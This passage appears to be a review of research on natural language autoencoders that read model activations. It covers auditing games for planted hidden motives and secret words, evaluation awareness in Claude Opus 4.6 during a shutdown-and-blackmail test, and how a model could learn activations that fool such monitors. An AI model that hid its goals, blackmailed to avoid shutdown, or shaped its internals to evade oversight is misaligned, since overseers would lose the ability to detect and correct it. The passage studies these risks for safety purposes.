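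Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to test for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. They worded the question in 32 ways, and for almost all of them the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal something useful, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the text alone, so the method may have less to add for the best current models.

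Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always bring better answers. Every score rose early in training. The scores for a book's period and for the technique behind a mathematical answer later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding the verbalizer for true claims throughout training made it vague, but doing so only briefly at the end made its claims more accurate without much harm to the other results.

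Tests with planted secrets also gave mixed results. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve Taboo models and found that the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers came from the original models, so they had never learned the secrets, but a verbalizer could still guess a word from hints in the text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this risk by reading the activation at the start of the model's reply, before the reply contained any hints. For six secret words, they had more success with activations from an earlier layer than with those from the layer they had trained on.

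In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and described only the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tried. An auditor can use the method only if they have an earlier version of the model without the secret.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the game with the hidden motive, an AI auditor that could read descriptions won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools won less than 3% of the time. When auditors could search the text that contained the invented documents, they found those documents almost at once with ordinary search, and the descriptions didn't help.

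The win rate also depended on which layer was read, and an investigator of a real model might choose the wrong one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the network, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. At their usual depth, two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connects them.

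The verbalizer in this game was a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. It might sometimes have mentioned the study because of that knowledge, regardless of what the activation contained. A useful null control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 and count how often it still mentions reward models.

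The game is evidence that the method can find a hidden motive. But even if we take the 15% at face value, an auditor with that success rate would miss a hidden motive about 85% of the time, so a failed search gives little support for the claim that a model has none.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the unspoken suspicion

The method's best-known finding can't be checked against a known true reading. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether it would blackmail an engineer in an invented situation where it learned that he would soon shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the method's description of one of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

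Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for such suspicions systematically. They described activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any description referred to one. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never said that it was being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

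Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was generally higher on tests than on ordinary use, exceeding 5% on 10 of 16 tests. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They found this direction without the autoencoder, by comparing activations on prompts that did and did not mention testing. They also asked Claude to rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

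These checks make it hard to dismiss the finding as an invention of the verbalizer, but they do not show how often the model suspects a test. If the procedure wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each, and about 39% of those with 500. It can also miss suspicions. In the blackmail test, the measured percentage was lower than the percentage of transcripts in which the model openly said it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their percentages are useful only for comparisons.

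Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection. The activations might record that a prompt looks artificial, or that it has the format of a benchmark, without recording any belief about being tested. All three checks would then give the same results. So there is strong evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it is a belief about being tested. Researchers could try to separate these explanations with prompts that look artificial but are clearly not tests, such as a form letter from a real customer.

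Comparing methods has not answered this question. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compared three ways of putting evaluation awareness into words: asking the model, having a trained reader answer questions about activations, and using a natural language autoencoder. The methods disagreed and failed in different ways, and the autoencoder sometimes gave no clue.

The measured effect of changing a prompt can also serve as ground truth in ordinary models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often a model misstated what a function does. A method that explains the model's behaviour should predict such effects. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted them no better than a method given only the transcript. This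 is perhaps the most worrying of the results, because nobody planted anything in these models and the ground truth comes from counting.

### When the instrument is itself a network

Physicists can explain how an electron microscope forms an image, and this helps them decide which images to trust. Nobody can give a comparable explanation of how a verbalizer produces a description. Its makers know every weight and every step of its training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may add its own conclusions to what the activation contains.

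People have a theory of what the training rewards, but it has been useful mainly for predicting errors. Denamganaï argued from the training objective that descriptions would pick out the right activation but do poorly at excluding false claims about it, and the experiment found this. The same theory explains why claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about names. Readers can't use it to determine whether a particular sentence about the model's plans is true.

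A copy of the target is useful as the instrument because it starts with the same way of encoding things, but it may also share the target's blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such blind spots in a related kind of reader, also a retrained copy of the target, that answers questions about activations. If a model has learned not to talk about something, a copy of it may avoid the subject too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that step 4 works against this, since leaving out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild. Their auditing game gives this idea some support, because the target had learned to conceal its motive and the descriptions sometimes revealed it anyway.

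Someone could train a second autoencoder to explain the verbalizer, but would then need a reason to trust that one too. Anthropic's most convincing cases avoid this regress by testing descriptions against other kinds of evidence. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's description indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation, and about half the time the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause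 and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

Readers can accept these results without understanding the verbalizer, because anyone can check the rhyme and the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour. For a hidden aim in a real model, there may be no faulty data to find, and the correct answer is known only for models in which someone planted the aim.

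Any calibration could also stop being valid. Anthropic keeps the target model fixed while training the autoencoder, so the model cannot adapt to it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that a company might one day reward a model for activations with harmless-looking descriptions. The model could then learn to produce such activations whatever it was computing, and it would no longer resemble the models on which researchers had tested the method.
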